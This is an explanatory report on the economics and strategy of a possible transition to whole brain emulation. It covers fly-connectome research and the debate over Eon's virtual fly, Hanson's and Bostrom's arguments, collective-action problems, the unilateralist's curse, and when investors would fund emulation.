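# Strategic incentives during a transition to whole brain emulation

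## What is whole brain emulation, and what would a transition to it involve?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for copying a particular human mind into software. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to build a working model of it, then run the model on a computer. A good enough copy would have the person's memories, reason as the person did and, given some means of seeing and acting, be able to do the person's job. Each running copy is called an emulation, or an "upload", "bot" or "em" in older texts.

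Nobody has emulated a human brain, and no laboratory is close. But economists and philosophers have argued for three decades about who would pay for the technology if it came within reach, whether rivals would race, who would consent to a scan, and what the first emulated people would want. In this report, the transition means the period from serious investment in human whole brain emulation until emulations do most paid work. Choices made during that period could determine much of what follows. Since no transition has happened, the evidence about those choices consists mostly of economic argument, a few simple models and published debate. The technical evidence is firmer, though most of it comes from fruit flies.

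WBE and artificial intelligence are different routes to thinking machines. AI developers design or train a system to perform tasks, without using a particular brain as the template. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting a program to a new computer, which requires the programmer to know the language of the old code but not how the program works. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small parts such as neurons and synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. A language model that writes like a person is not an emulation, because it does not reproduce the behaviour of a particular brain's parts. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* draws a parallel with aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or muscles. An emulation would have the loyalties and grudges of the person whose brain was copied, and its makers might be unable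 to explain any of them.

Emulation also requires more than simulation. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* defines it as an artificial system reproducing all the relevant behaviours of the original by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* compares a simulation to a weather model, which can predict next week's temperature and fail for next month's, and an emulation to an emulator of an old games console, which keeps running the old games correctly because it reproduces the logic of the hardware. How much biological detail a brain emulation would need is an open question. Whether it would feel anything is also open, but Hanson pointed out that it would act as if it did and that many people would believe it. That belief may be enough for predicting behaviour.

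Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, framed the economic discussion in his 1994 essay, where he argued that emulations would bring fast copying, falling wages and rising total wealth. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a technical roadmap that grew out of an expert workshop, which did not address the social consequences. Late in 2008 Hanson debated those consequences on the blog Overcoming Bias with Carl Shulman, the economist James Miller and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is about groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. The longest treatment is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), revised and enlarged in 2018. Hanson assumes that emulations are already cheap, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other AI is less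 than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. The book mostly describes the world at the end of the transition and gives less attention to how people get there.

### Scanning, cell models and computing power

Scanning records the brain's structure. Technicians stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault 2026) reports that these corrections took 33 person-years for the first version of the complete fly brain map. The result is a connectome, a record of which neurons connect to which and at how many points. Slicing destroys the brain, and Hanson expects the first human scans to do so too.

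A connectome is a wiring diagram and does nothing by itself. Models of brain cells supply the rules by which signals move through it. The usual simple rule, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats a cell rather like a leaky bucket. Incoming signals raise its voltage, the voltage drains away over time, and when it reaches a threshold the cell fires and resets. In symbols,

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I

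where V is the cell's voltage, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming current, R the cell's resistance and τ the time the leak takes. The connectome gives only part of what the equation needs. It contains the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength or delay, and it leaves out each cell's electrical properties and the way learning alters connections. Researchers must guess these quantities or fit them to recordings from living brains, which is why the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) treats recording brain activity as a capability in its own right, next to mapping and modelling.

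Computing power determines how large a model can run, and how fast. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, it simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed, which took roughly ten hours. The team had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A supercomputer can evidently hold the right number of neurons, but this model was still nowhere near an emulation of the person scanned.

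Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) estimates when WBE might arrive, given uncertainty about these inputs and about funding. The model draws random values for the uncertain quantities many times and counts the outcomes. It gave a significant chance of WBE before 2064, if WBE is feasible at all, and the technology that delayed it varied between runs. The date rests on assumptions that are now twelve years old. The finding about delays is more useful today, because the order in which the technologies mature affects how a race would go.

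### The state of the field in late 2026

Researchers have combined all three technologies in the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, led from Princeton, published a connectome of an adult female's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome into a running model. They gave every neuron identical settings and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one constant, which they tuned by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, but *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that when researchers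 activated the named cells in live flies, some predictions held and others failed. The successful predictions concern a few reflexes, mainly feeding and grooming.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu heads engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, and says the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour. The team joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a few output neurons set commands such as turning or walking speed. Controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly turn these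 commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next. The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. The team chose by hand how strongly brain activity should affect the body, and largely left out hunger, hormones and learning.

Outsiders could check only some of this. Eon had put the code for its brain model online, but that model had already been described in 2024. Eon had not released the new part, the link from brain to body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time.

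Neuroscientists objected mainly that the virtual body, rather than the connectome, produced the fly's behavior. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed at sugar, otherwise walk) would have given much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system, about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. This "digital sphinx" walked. A walking fly on a screen is therefore no evidence that Eon's connectome contributed anything, though the experiment doesn't prove that it contributed nothing. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* also quotes Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia research campus in Virginia, who thought any random network might work as well. The article says Eon used reinforcement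 learning to join the parts, but Eon's post describes imitation-trained controllers and hand-set links. The missing code would settle which is right.

Some of the criticism came from Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser, who said he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson reposted the comment. Hanson also advises Eon, which is relevant to his writing on the economics of emulation. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. If so, the brain models of 2024 were already partial uploads before Eon used them, and the word "upload" doesn't distinguish Eon's fly from those models.

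The maps have improved since. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. The cord's roughly 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated steps. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a wiring diagram that joins brain and cord, which SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes as the first complete one. On 3 September, Janelia, Google and others published a diagram of the male fly's nervous system, which has 166,691 neurons (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*) and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Within days hobbyists had the male connectome "playing" video games. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked at the demos whose code he could find and judged that most of them did not show a full loop from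 sensation to movement. The maker of one said it had overtrained on a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as the fly brain in the 2024 map. A human has about 86 billion, some 1,200 times as many as a mouse and 600,000 times as many as the fly. Alex Wissner-Gross, Eon's co-founder, called the step to the mouse a question "of scale, not of kind", and the company hopes to reach the mouse within two years. His argument is weaker because the method has not yet worked at the scale of a fly. Asimov Press hopes for fly or fish-larva emulations perhaps within years and a human one in the next few decades. Many fly researchers had thought even an uploaded fly was decades off. Januszewski and Jain, who build the mapping tools, call modelling the human brain "out of reach" for now.

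### What follows from being software

Suppose it worked. Most of the strategic consequences would come from the fact that the resulting worker is a file.

The most important feature of emulations is that they can be copied. In Hanson's description, a computer reads out the state of one emulation and writes it into new hardware, creating two identical minds that diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or schooling. If one emulated contract lawyer is good at the work, ten thousand copies will be too, so the supply of lawyers depends on how fast factories can build computers and who will lend the money, which affects wages. Training becomes a one-time expense spread over every copy, much as a software company spreads the cost of writing a program over its sales.

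An emulation could also run faster or slower than a human brain. Hanson estimates that cost would rise roughly in proportion to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through a subjective year in just under nine hours, and about 83 subjective years in a calendar month. If emulations ran that fast, a project a month ahead of its rivals might have more than a month's advantage. But Hanson cautions that early emulations would work alongside ordinary people and machines built for human speeds, so the extra hardware might not pay for itself. He also doubts that speed alone would do much for economic growth.

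Saving a copy of a mind takes few resources under the same assumptions. An emulation could archive a copy of itself every five subjective minutes, by Hanson's estimate, and restart from the latest one after an accident. It could also make a copy in the morning to do a day's work and end that copy in the evening. Hanson expects emulations to see this as forgetting a day rather than dying. The economics of short-lived copies depends heavily on this guess about psychology.

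Because emulations can be copied, they can also be stolen. A thief with one file could run any number of captive copies in secret and torture them without leaving a physical trace. Hanson expects most emulations to fear this and to spend heavily on security, though he adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Theft would also be a form of piracy, and could wipe out the return for whoever paid to create the emulation.

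### Stages of a transition

The table below divides the transition into stages. A "project" is any firm, state programme or consortium trying to build the first useful human emulation.

| Stage | Condition | Actors, and a choice each faces |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No human emulation works | Investor: pay for brain mapping now, or wait for others to do it. Laboratory: publish its methods or keep them. State: start a programme of its own or stay out |
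| First costly emulation | One project has a working emulation that costs more to run than a comparable worker earns | Project: sell access, or use the emulation privately. Candidate: accept or refuse a scan that destroys the brain. Emulation: agree to copies or resist |
| Emulations cheaper than workers | Running an emulation costs less than hiring a person for the same job | Firm: replace staff now or later. Worker: rely on wages or buy assets. Government: tax copying, restrict it or permit it |
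| Emulation economy | Emulations do most paid work | Emulation: make another copy or stop. Human owner: hold assets or sell. Legislature: count votes by mind, or some other way |

Progress from the second stage to the third depends on how the cost of an emulation's hardware, power and loan interest compares with the wage for the job. In Hanson's 1994 account, the change is abrupt because emulations would be productive from the start, attracting investment that would rapidly increase their numbers. If computers are expensive, the second stage might instead last for years, long enough for rivals to catch up and legislatures to act. Hanson estimates that in the final stage the economy would double every few weeks and the era would end within a year or two. He bases this partly on earlier jumps in growth between foraging, farming and industry, which are very few cases to extrapolate from.

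The transition also involves more people as it progresses. During the research stage, a few funders and laboratories can speed up, slow down or steer the work, and most of the public has no reason to pay attention. Once emulations work for less than human wages, millions of firms and workers have a pressing reason to act, but hardly any of them can change the outcome alone.

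## When does it pay to shape the transition instead of adapting to it?

Anyone who expects emulations to arrive can adapt to the transition or try to shape it. Adapting means improving one's own position while taking the transition as given, for example by buying shares in computer makers. Shaping means trying to change how the transition goes for everyone, for example by paying for research on the legal rights of copies. Both take money and time, so doing more of one leaves less for the other.

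Economists have a simple rule for when shaping is worth the cost. An actor's influence, p, is the change in the probability of an outcome that its effort brings about. Its stake, v, is how much more the better outcome is worth to it than the worse one. If the effort costs c, shaping pays when

p · v > c

A planner acting for everyone would use the same influence and the same cost, but would add up all the stakes:

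p · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) > c

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 8 billion people each value a better transition at $1 million, and a $1,000 contribution raises its probability by one in a billion. The contributor expects to gain a tenth of a cent, while humanity as a whole expects to gain $8 million. A state that counted only the gains to its 330 million citizens would expect $330,000, so it should pay the $1,000. But it would refuse to pay $1 million for the same improvement, even though humanity's expected gain is eight times that price.

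To break even, the selfish contributor would need an influence of one in a thousand, a million times what she has. The planner would need only about one in eight trillion. Efforts with an influence between those two figures would benefit humanity, but no selfish person in the example has a reason to make them. The gap grows with the population because only the planner counts the benefit to each additional person.

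People may disagree about which transition is better, though the example assumes they agree. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most humans to benefit materially but the gains to be more unequal than in the change from farming to industry. If 5 billion people stood to gain $1 million each and 3 billion stood to lose the same amount each, the contribution would be worth $2 million to humanity instead of $8 million, and the losers would have a reason to fund an opposing campaign.

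### Why foresight is not enough

The table applies the illustration to four kinds of actor.

| Actor | What it counts | Expected gain from the $1,000 | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Near-term private gain | Nothing | Ignores the transition until it affects pay or prices |
| Far-sighted and selfish | Its own gains, including later ones | A tenth of a cent | Adapts early |
| Far-sighted and altruistic | Everyone's gains, equally with its own | $8 million | Shapes, with its own money |
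| Planner | Everyone's gains | $8 million | Shapes, and can make others pay |

Myopic actors may be common. In *Choices*, a later chapter of the book, Hanson writes that many people care so little about the non-immediate future that it doesn't matter to them how an emulation era turns out. Better forecasting would not by itself make shaping pay, even for a selfish investor with perfect foresight. Suppose she knows the year in which emulations will undercut wages and which firms will own the hardware. She might turn $1,000 of the right shares into $50,000 (another invented figure), but $1,000 spent on shaping would still bring her only a tenth of a cent, because foresight doesn't increase her influence. Even if she foresaw that a bad transition would cost her a fortune of $1 billion, the contribution would be worth one dollar to her. She would need a stake of more than $1 trillion before it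 paid.

So if everyone became an excellent forecaster and nothing else changed, many individuals would be well prepared. Millions of people who meant only to adapt might still bring the transition forward, because their investments in computer makers would make the hardware easier to finance.

Forecasts help with shaping the transition when they show where a small effort would have a large effect. They also matter more to altruists, who have a reason to use them this way. Even slight altruism can be enough to justify the expense. In the illustration, someone who valued a dollar to a stranger at one eight-thousandth of a dollar to herself would break even. But she has only her own money, whereas a planner with the same values can also raise taxes. Spending her money here also means giving up the good it could do elsewhere. If another charity could turn $1,000 into $10 million of benefit, she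 should give the money to that charity.

### Free riders and uninformed voters

A better transition would be a public good, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose that 100 million people each made the $1,000 contribution and that the effects simply added up. The probability of the better outcome would rise by ten percentage points, which is worth $100,000 to every person alive, so each contributor would be $99,000 ahead. But any one of them could have kept the $1,000 and lost only a tenth of a cent of that benefit. Economists call this free riding, and it makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players.

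In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to serve their common interest, even when all their members know what it is. They succeed when somebody can compel payment, as a state does with taxes, or when the organisation also offers something that only members receive. Olson thought that Americans joined farm and medical associations partly for insurance, journals or help with lawsuits, and that the associations' lobbying was a by-product. Small groups do better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. One member may even have enough at stake to pay the whole bill.

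Olson's argument suggests that a handful of chip makers or scanning firms would organise long before the workers whom emulations might replace. Emulations may also organise more easily than humans. Hanson expects the copies of about a thousand original people to earn most of the wages in an emulation economy, and each family of copies to act together in politics. A thousand such families would find it far easier to share the cost of lobbying than 8 billion humans would. This advantage depends on Hanson's guess that copies of the same person would trust one another.

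Contingent pledges can make it easier to fund a campaign to shape the transition. Nobody pays unless enough others have also promised to, so contributors needn't fear wasting their money on a campaign that never reaches a useful size. Hanson lists contingent donations among the institutions that emulations might use more than people do now. People would still be tempted to leave the pledging to others, unless each believed that the scheme would fail without her.

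Voting has a similar problem, even though casting a ballot takes little effort and a government can tax free riders. Anthony Downs pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voting well requires information, which takes time to collect. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election and that the better policy on emulations is worth $20,000 to her. Casting an informed vote is then worth a fifth of a cent to her, too little to justify an evening's reading, so her ignorance is reasonable. Downs added that people learn most about the policies that affect how they earn their living, so firms that sell emulations would know the details of a copying law much better than the public would.

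The calculation changes for a voter who cares about her fellow citizens. If the better policy is worth $20,000 to each of 330 million people, her informed vote is worth $660,000 to them combined. A larger electorate makes her less likely to decide the result, but more people benefit when she does, so for an altruist the two effects roughly cancel. Voters who act this way would weaken Downs's conclusion.

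What people say about the distant future is weak evidence that they would try to shape it. *Choices* cites a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues in which people judged possible societies of 2050. They cared mostly about how warm, honest and friendly future people would be, and hardly at all about wealth, poverty, freedom or disease. Hanson suggests that people think about remote events abstractly, and that abstract thinking serves partly to make a good impression on others. This is his interpretation rather than the study's result, but it fits people's incentives, since someone whose opinion has almost no effect on what happens loses nothing by holding an attractive one.

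### When one actor's influence is large

Everything so far depends on p being tiny. For some actors it wouldn't be.

Shaping the transition can pay partly because hardly anyone else is working on it. Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on emulation policy raises the chance of a good transition by one percentage point. The eleventh person to join would add about 0.14 points, and the 10,001st about a thousandth of that. Even the eleventh person, with her stake of $1 million, expects to gain only about $1,400 for herself, so a selfish person would still look for better-paid work. Her contribution would be worth about $11 trillion to humanity.

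There is some evidence that the question is neglected. In George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a funding proposal dated 2015, Hanson reports that no person or organisation had deliberately paid for his study of emulation's social effects. He could do it because he had tenure and could choose how to spend his time. The proposal budgeted $264,525 over three years for a similar study of AI built from ordinary software, and Hanson predicted that without the grant nobody would do that work for a while. Grant applicants have an obvious reason to make such predictions, so his account of his own past funding is stronger evidence. However, a field may also lack researchers because nobody knows how to do useful work in it.

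A decision can also have a large influence because it comes early. A founder who writes the charter of the first emulation project, before it has any investors, can add a few sentences that give each emulation a veto over copying. Ten years later, the same change might require a court case or a new law. Hanson expects ordinary people to have a far smaller share of influence on the world after the transition than before it, so any who want to act have a special reason to do so early.

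The effects of early decisions are hard to predict. Hanson's proposal describes the transition to emulations as especially jerky and therefore especially hard to forecast, which is why he concentrated on what comes afterwards. An actor who might easily push in the wrong direction has less influence than it seems. If an early decision changes the probability of a good outcome by one in a thousand, but the person making it has only a 55 per cent chance of raising that probability rather than lowering it, her expected influence is one in ten thousand.

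The third possibility is that one actor can proceed without anyone's permission. Such an actor may have great influence by going ahead, but almost none by holding back if others are willing to proceed. Hanson gave the example of emulated contract lawyers in 1994. If even a few of them will accept copying whenever wages exceed some low minimum, and nobody stops them by force, they will keep making copies until wages fall to about that level, almost regardless of what the other lawyers prefer. The first lawyer to accept can transform the profession, but once ten have accepted, the refusal of any one of them changes very little because the other nine can supply the market.

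### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in their 2016 article *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the ability to act alone can do harm even in the hands of well-meaning people. (Bostrom and Sandberg also wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation.) The curse arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each must judge, with some error, whether it would do good. The action happens if the most optimistic of them favours it, and that person is more likely than the others to have overestimated its value.

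An example, again with invented numbers, shows the size of the effect. Suppose five projects each have a working method for turning a brain scan into an emulation, and any of them could post it online. Publication would do more harm than good, because thieves could then run stolen scans. Each project considers the question honestly, carefully and without greed, but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41 per cent. With ten projects, that chance rises to about 65 per cent.

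Restraint by one project reduces the risk only a little. If one of the five promised never to publish, the risk would fall from 41 to 34 per cent. With twenty projects, the same promise would lower an 88 per cent risk by about one percentage point. A majority vote among the five would cut the risk to below 1 per cent, because three of them would have to make the same mistake. The gain is smaller if the projects all rely on the same flawed report, because their errors would then coincide and the risk, with or without a vote, would move towards the 10 per cent that a single project faces.

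Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a "principle of conformity" for these situations. People who can act alone should lean towards what the group would decide. They can share their evidence, take a vote or defer to some legitimate authority. If they can't communicate, each should ask what it would mean if she were the only one in favour. If four competent rivals have the same method and have all kept it secret, for example, that is a reason to think publishing it is a mistake.

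The same reasoning applies to vetoes. If any one of five actors could veto something beneficial, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 41 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimous consent is therefore no safer in general. The principle also deals only with honest mistakes. A project that goes first because it expects to earn billions isn't making one, and learning that the others disapprove won't change how much it expects to earn.

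### Hanson's baseline and his advice

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson aims to predict before recommending. He applies standard economics and other sciences to a lightly regulated world, and hopes that policy insight will follow. Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), a sympathetic review, quotes him calling the result a "no-action baseline" and admitting that the book contains only the beginnings of policy analysis. The reviewer still wanted to know whether people can choose a different future or are merely following a path.

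The rule for shaping supports Hanson's order of work, in which the baseline comes first. Influence is the difference between the probability of an outcome with the effort and without it, so estimating it requires some idea of what would happen anyway. But Hanson's baseline describes a world where almost nobody regulates, which is not quite the baseline an individual needs. If a single altruist does nothing, governments, unions and firms will all still be trying to get their way. If a legislature was going to restrict copying regardless, a campaign to restrict it adds less than Hanson's baseline suggests.

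In the book's closing chapters, Hanson gives advice on both adapting to the transition and shaping it. He recommends that people who want to survive in an emulation economy own assets that do not depend on wages. For policy, he suggests speeding up research on cell models, encouraging people to diversify their portfolios, and mixing human and emulation institutions so that the two groups rely on the same ones. Encouraging diversification shapes the transition by getting other people to adapt. He also names some likely market failures for a government to correct: emulations that run too fast, cities that are not dense enough, and too much spending on negotiation.

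He says altruists who want good policy can study it, push for it, join compatible groups or learn relevant skills. They can also earn money to pay others to do the work, or save it to spend later. These options suit people with limited influence, because a group pools many small contributions and people whose talents lie elsewhere can pay a specialist.

Saving is harder to assess. An emulation economy that doubled every few weeks might multiply a fund enormously, but other people's wealth would also be growing, and a fund that only kept pace would command the same share of the world's resources as before. For example, if $1,000 grew to $10,000 while each dollar's influence fell to a hundredth of what it was, the altruist would lose nine-tenths of her influence by waiting. Saving makes more sense if she expects to know much more later about what would help, and if the important decisions will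 still be open then. If early choices will settle those decisions, she should spend now.

None of these recommendations would stop the competition that drives Hanson's scenario. In 1994 he argued that people would do better to accept emulations, or at worst tax them, than to try to delay or segregate them. The *Introduction* explains why he doubts that stronger measures would work. Evolution requires only that individuals differ and that some leave more descendants than others. To prevent it from determining the future, people would have to control almost all reproduction everywhere, including the copying of emulations. Hanson thinks half-measures could fail entirely. Even if most places limit copying, the emulations who evade the limits will multiply and eventually make up most of the population.

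### Bostrom's case for coordination

Bostrom saw the same competitive forces as a reason to seek coordination. His essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) challenged the belief that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life, and described two ways it might do the reverse. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules that work better, until the economy is full of intelligent processes but contains no conscious person who benefits from them. In the other, minds remain conscious, but competition eliminates play, art, humour and affection once these stop helping anyone get work done. Either could happen without anyone wanting it, because those who gave up a little more of what they valued would outcompete those who refused.

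Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy to change which kinds of mind prosper. That would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. It might use taxes and subsidies to help minds living worthwhile lives compete with pure workers. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom adds that a singleton could prevent a race to burn up the resources of space, an outcome taken from a model of Hanson's. It could also stop one state or elite from using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else. He acknowledges that winning such an advantage is one way to become a singleton, and suggests that creating one beforehand could lead to a fairer distribution. The danger is that a bad singleton would have no rivals to correct it.

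Hanson and Bostrom disagree less about evolution than it seems. Hanson says that adaptive behaviour may be bad for life as a whole, but he expects emulations to stay recognisably human because brains will at first be too complex for anyone to redesign usefully. He thinks emulations might lose some interest in art, sex or parenting but would still mostly find life worth living. Bostrom's first scenario needs minds that engineers can take apart and rebuild, so it could only begin once such redesign became possible. Both could be right about different periods. *Choices* excludes the emulation era's effects on later ages, and those effects are what worry Bostrom.

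Bostrom and Hanson differ more over whether people could coordinate in time. Bostrom has pointed to the long growth of political organisation from bands to city-states, nations and international bodies, and thinks the trend could end in a singleton. Hanson also sees a trend towards larger groups and agrees that people coordinate much better than they used to. But he says global control of reproduction will remain beyond "our meager abilities" for a long while, though distant descendants might manage it. Both extrapolate from history, and neither has a model that predicts when the necessary institutions would appear. If Hanson is right that the emulation era could begin within a century and last only a year or two, the institutions would have to exist before it started.

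Their disagreement affects the value of p for anyone deciding whether to help. Suppose that a copying agreement would work only if ten of the twelve states that can make the hardware signed it. A state that expects only three others to sign should spend its money on adapting, because its signature would not be enough to make the agreement work. If it expects exactly nine others to sign, its signature would be enough. States that are pessimistic about coordination could therefore cause the failure they predict, and optimism would help only if enough of the twelve shared it.

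## When would investors pay for whole brain emulation?

Investors are among the few people who could bring the transition forward while it is still at the research stage. Hanson worked through their reasoning in a November 2008 blog post, "Emulations Go Foom", reprinted with its comments in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in machine intelligence.) He assumes that once human emulation looks feasible, investors will estimate their chances of producing emulations of a given quality and cost. An emulation that costs more to run than any worker's wage has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that undercuts most wages would be worth "many trillions of dollars".

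Hanson then considers a project with a 1 per cent chance of success. At a cost of around a trillion dollars, it may already be worth attempting for society as a whole, but he thinks no investors with that much money could be persuaded to try. Once the cost falls below a billion dollars, he expects dozens of groups to try. The project therefore has to become about a thousand times cheaper before investors will fund it. He offers these figures as rough guesses without a model, but simple arithmetic can produce a gap of about that size.

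### Why the price has to fall so far

The most that an investor should pay today for a chance at emulation is

q · s · V / (1 + r)^T

where q is the chance of success, V the total value that success would create, s the share of that value the investor keeps, T the number of years until the money arrives, and r the yearly return she requires. The table uses invented numbers, with V set at $100 trillion.

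| Who is paying, and on what terms | Most worth paying for the project |
|---|---|
| A planner who counts all the value, with a 1% chance of success | $1 trillion |
| An investor who keeps 1% of the value | $10 billion |
| The same investor, if the return comes after ten years and she requires 20% a year | $1.6 billion |
| The same investor, if she believes the chance is only 0.5% | $0.8 billion |

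Imitation accounts for the largest drop. Rivals would learn from the first working emulation that the method works, and Hanson expects enough leaks to keep the leading project no more than about a year ahead. Once several firms offer emulated labour, they bid its price down towards the cost of the hardware, and their customers get most of the benefit. The 1 per cent share is invented but not absurd. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. Governments might also take the technology. In a comment on his debate post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman called it absurd to expect governments to knowingly leave the technology in private hands. An even chance of losing everything this way would halve each of the investor's figures.

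Delay matters because the investor could put her money elsewhere. At 20 per cent a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 16 cents today, and a dollar due in twenty years is worth less than 3 cents. If the return took twenty years instead of ten, the $1.6 billion in the table would shrink to about $260 million. For a planner discounting at 3 per cent a year, the same delay would reduce the trillion only to about $740 billion. Projects spread out their spending, which helps a little. Ten equal payments, one at the start of each year, could total $3.2 billion and still be worth $1.6 billion today.

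Hanson also doubts that backers would wait even when the expected returns justified it. Few investments are allowed "a decade of red ink", he writes, so most emulation projects would fail within ten years, and their failures would teach others what to avoid. Because rivals would get these lessons for free, each investor has a reason to let somebody else go first. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Engelbart had foreseen the broad features of later computer tools, but Hanson thinks such foresight did little to determine who gained from computers.

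The last obstacle is disbelief, which Hanson attributes to "too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims". Suppose there are 99 hopeless projects for every sound one with a 1 per cent chance of success, and an investor can't tell them apart. She should then give each project a 0.01 per cent chance and, on the ten-year terms in the table, pay no more than $16 million. Her caution would be reasonable, but the sound project would go unfunded too. A demonstration that only a sound project could give would therefore be worth a lot to its backers. A virtual fly whose movements may owe little to its brain model doesn't meet that standard.

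### What could bring investment forward

Some backers might pay for reasons other than profit. In "Billion Dollar Bots", his reply to Hanson, James Miller argued that whoever created the first emulation would gain tremendous prestige and a sure place in the history books, so many firms and rich individuals would do it even at a large loss. Prestige justifies more spending as the chance of success rises. A billionaire who valued that fame at $500 million would pay an extra $5 million for a 1 per cent chance of it, but an extra $250 million for a 50 per cent chance. He might therefore fund the last step long before emulations were profitable, but contribute little to the decades of brain mapping needed first.

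Miller also argued that a group with $300 million should rent computers rather than buy a $300 million machine, because it needs the hardware only long enough to prove that it has an emulation. If a thousand hours were enough, it could rent off-peak time on roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. Miller guessed that the first emulation might think at a tenth of human speed, in which case a thousand hours would give it about four days of experience. That would be enough for it to hold a conversation and show that it remembered its former life. Everyone would then expect costs to keep falling, and Miller thought this expectation would change the world years before emulations dominated the economy.

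Computing has since become a smaller part of the problem. The *Press & Media* page of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 names experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Asimov Press estimates that a human-scale model built from the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend much of their time moving data. At an illustrative $3 per processor per hour, running them for a thousand hours would cost $60 million. More detailed neurons would cost more to simulate. An investor who can rent the computers still has to pay for years of microscopy and recordings from living brains.

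Investors would find the wait easier if a project could sell partial products along the way. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Andrew Payne (2024) of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops mapping tools, lists possible uses of mammalian brain maps, including finding the faulty wiring behind brain disorders, screening drugs that might repair it and designing more efficient AI. Payne was appealing for partners, so the list reflects hopes for a market and isn't evidence that one exists. Earnings of $100 million a year for ten years from such work would be worth about $420 million today, discounted at the same 20 per cent, even if the project never produced a human emulation.

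One by-product has already found backers. SpiNNcloud Systems, a German firm, sells brain-inspired computers based on a chip that researchers developed within the Human Brain Project, a European research programme. EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* reports that in June 2025 the European Innovation Council selected the firm for €10 million in grants and equity. But a company can profit from chips or drug tests without ever scanning a person. Partial products bring human emulation nearer only if their makers keep working towards it, or if others can reuse what those makers learn.

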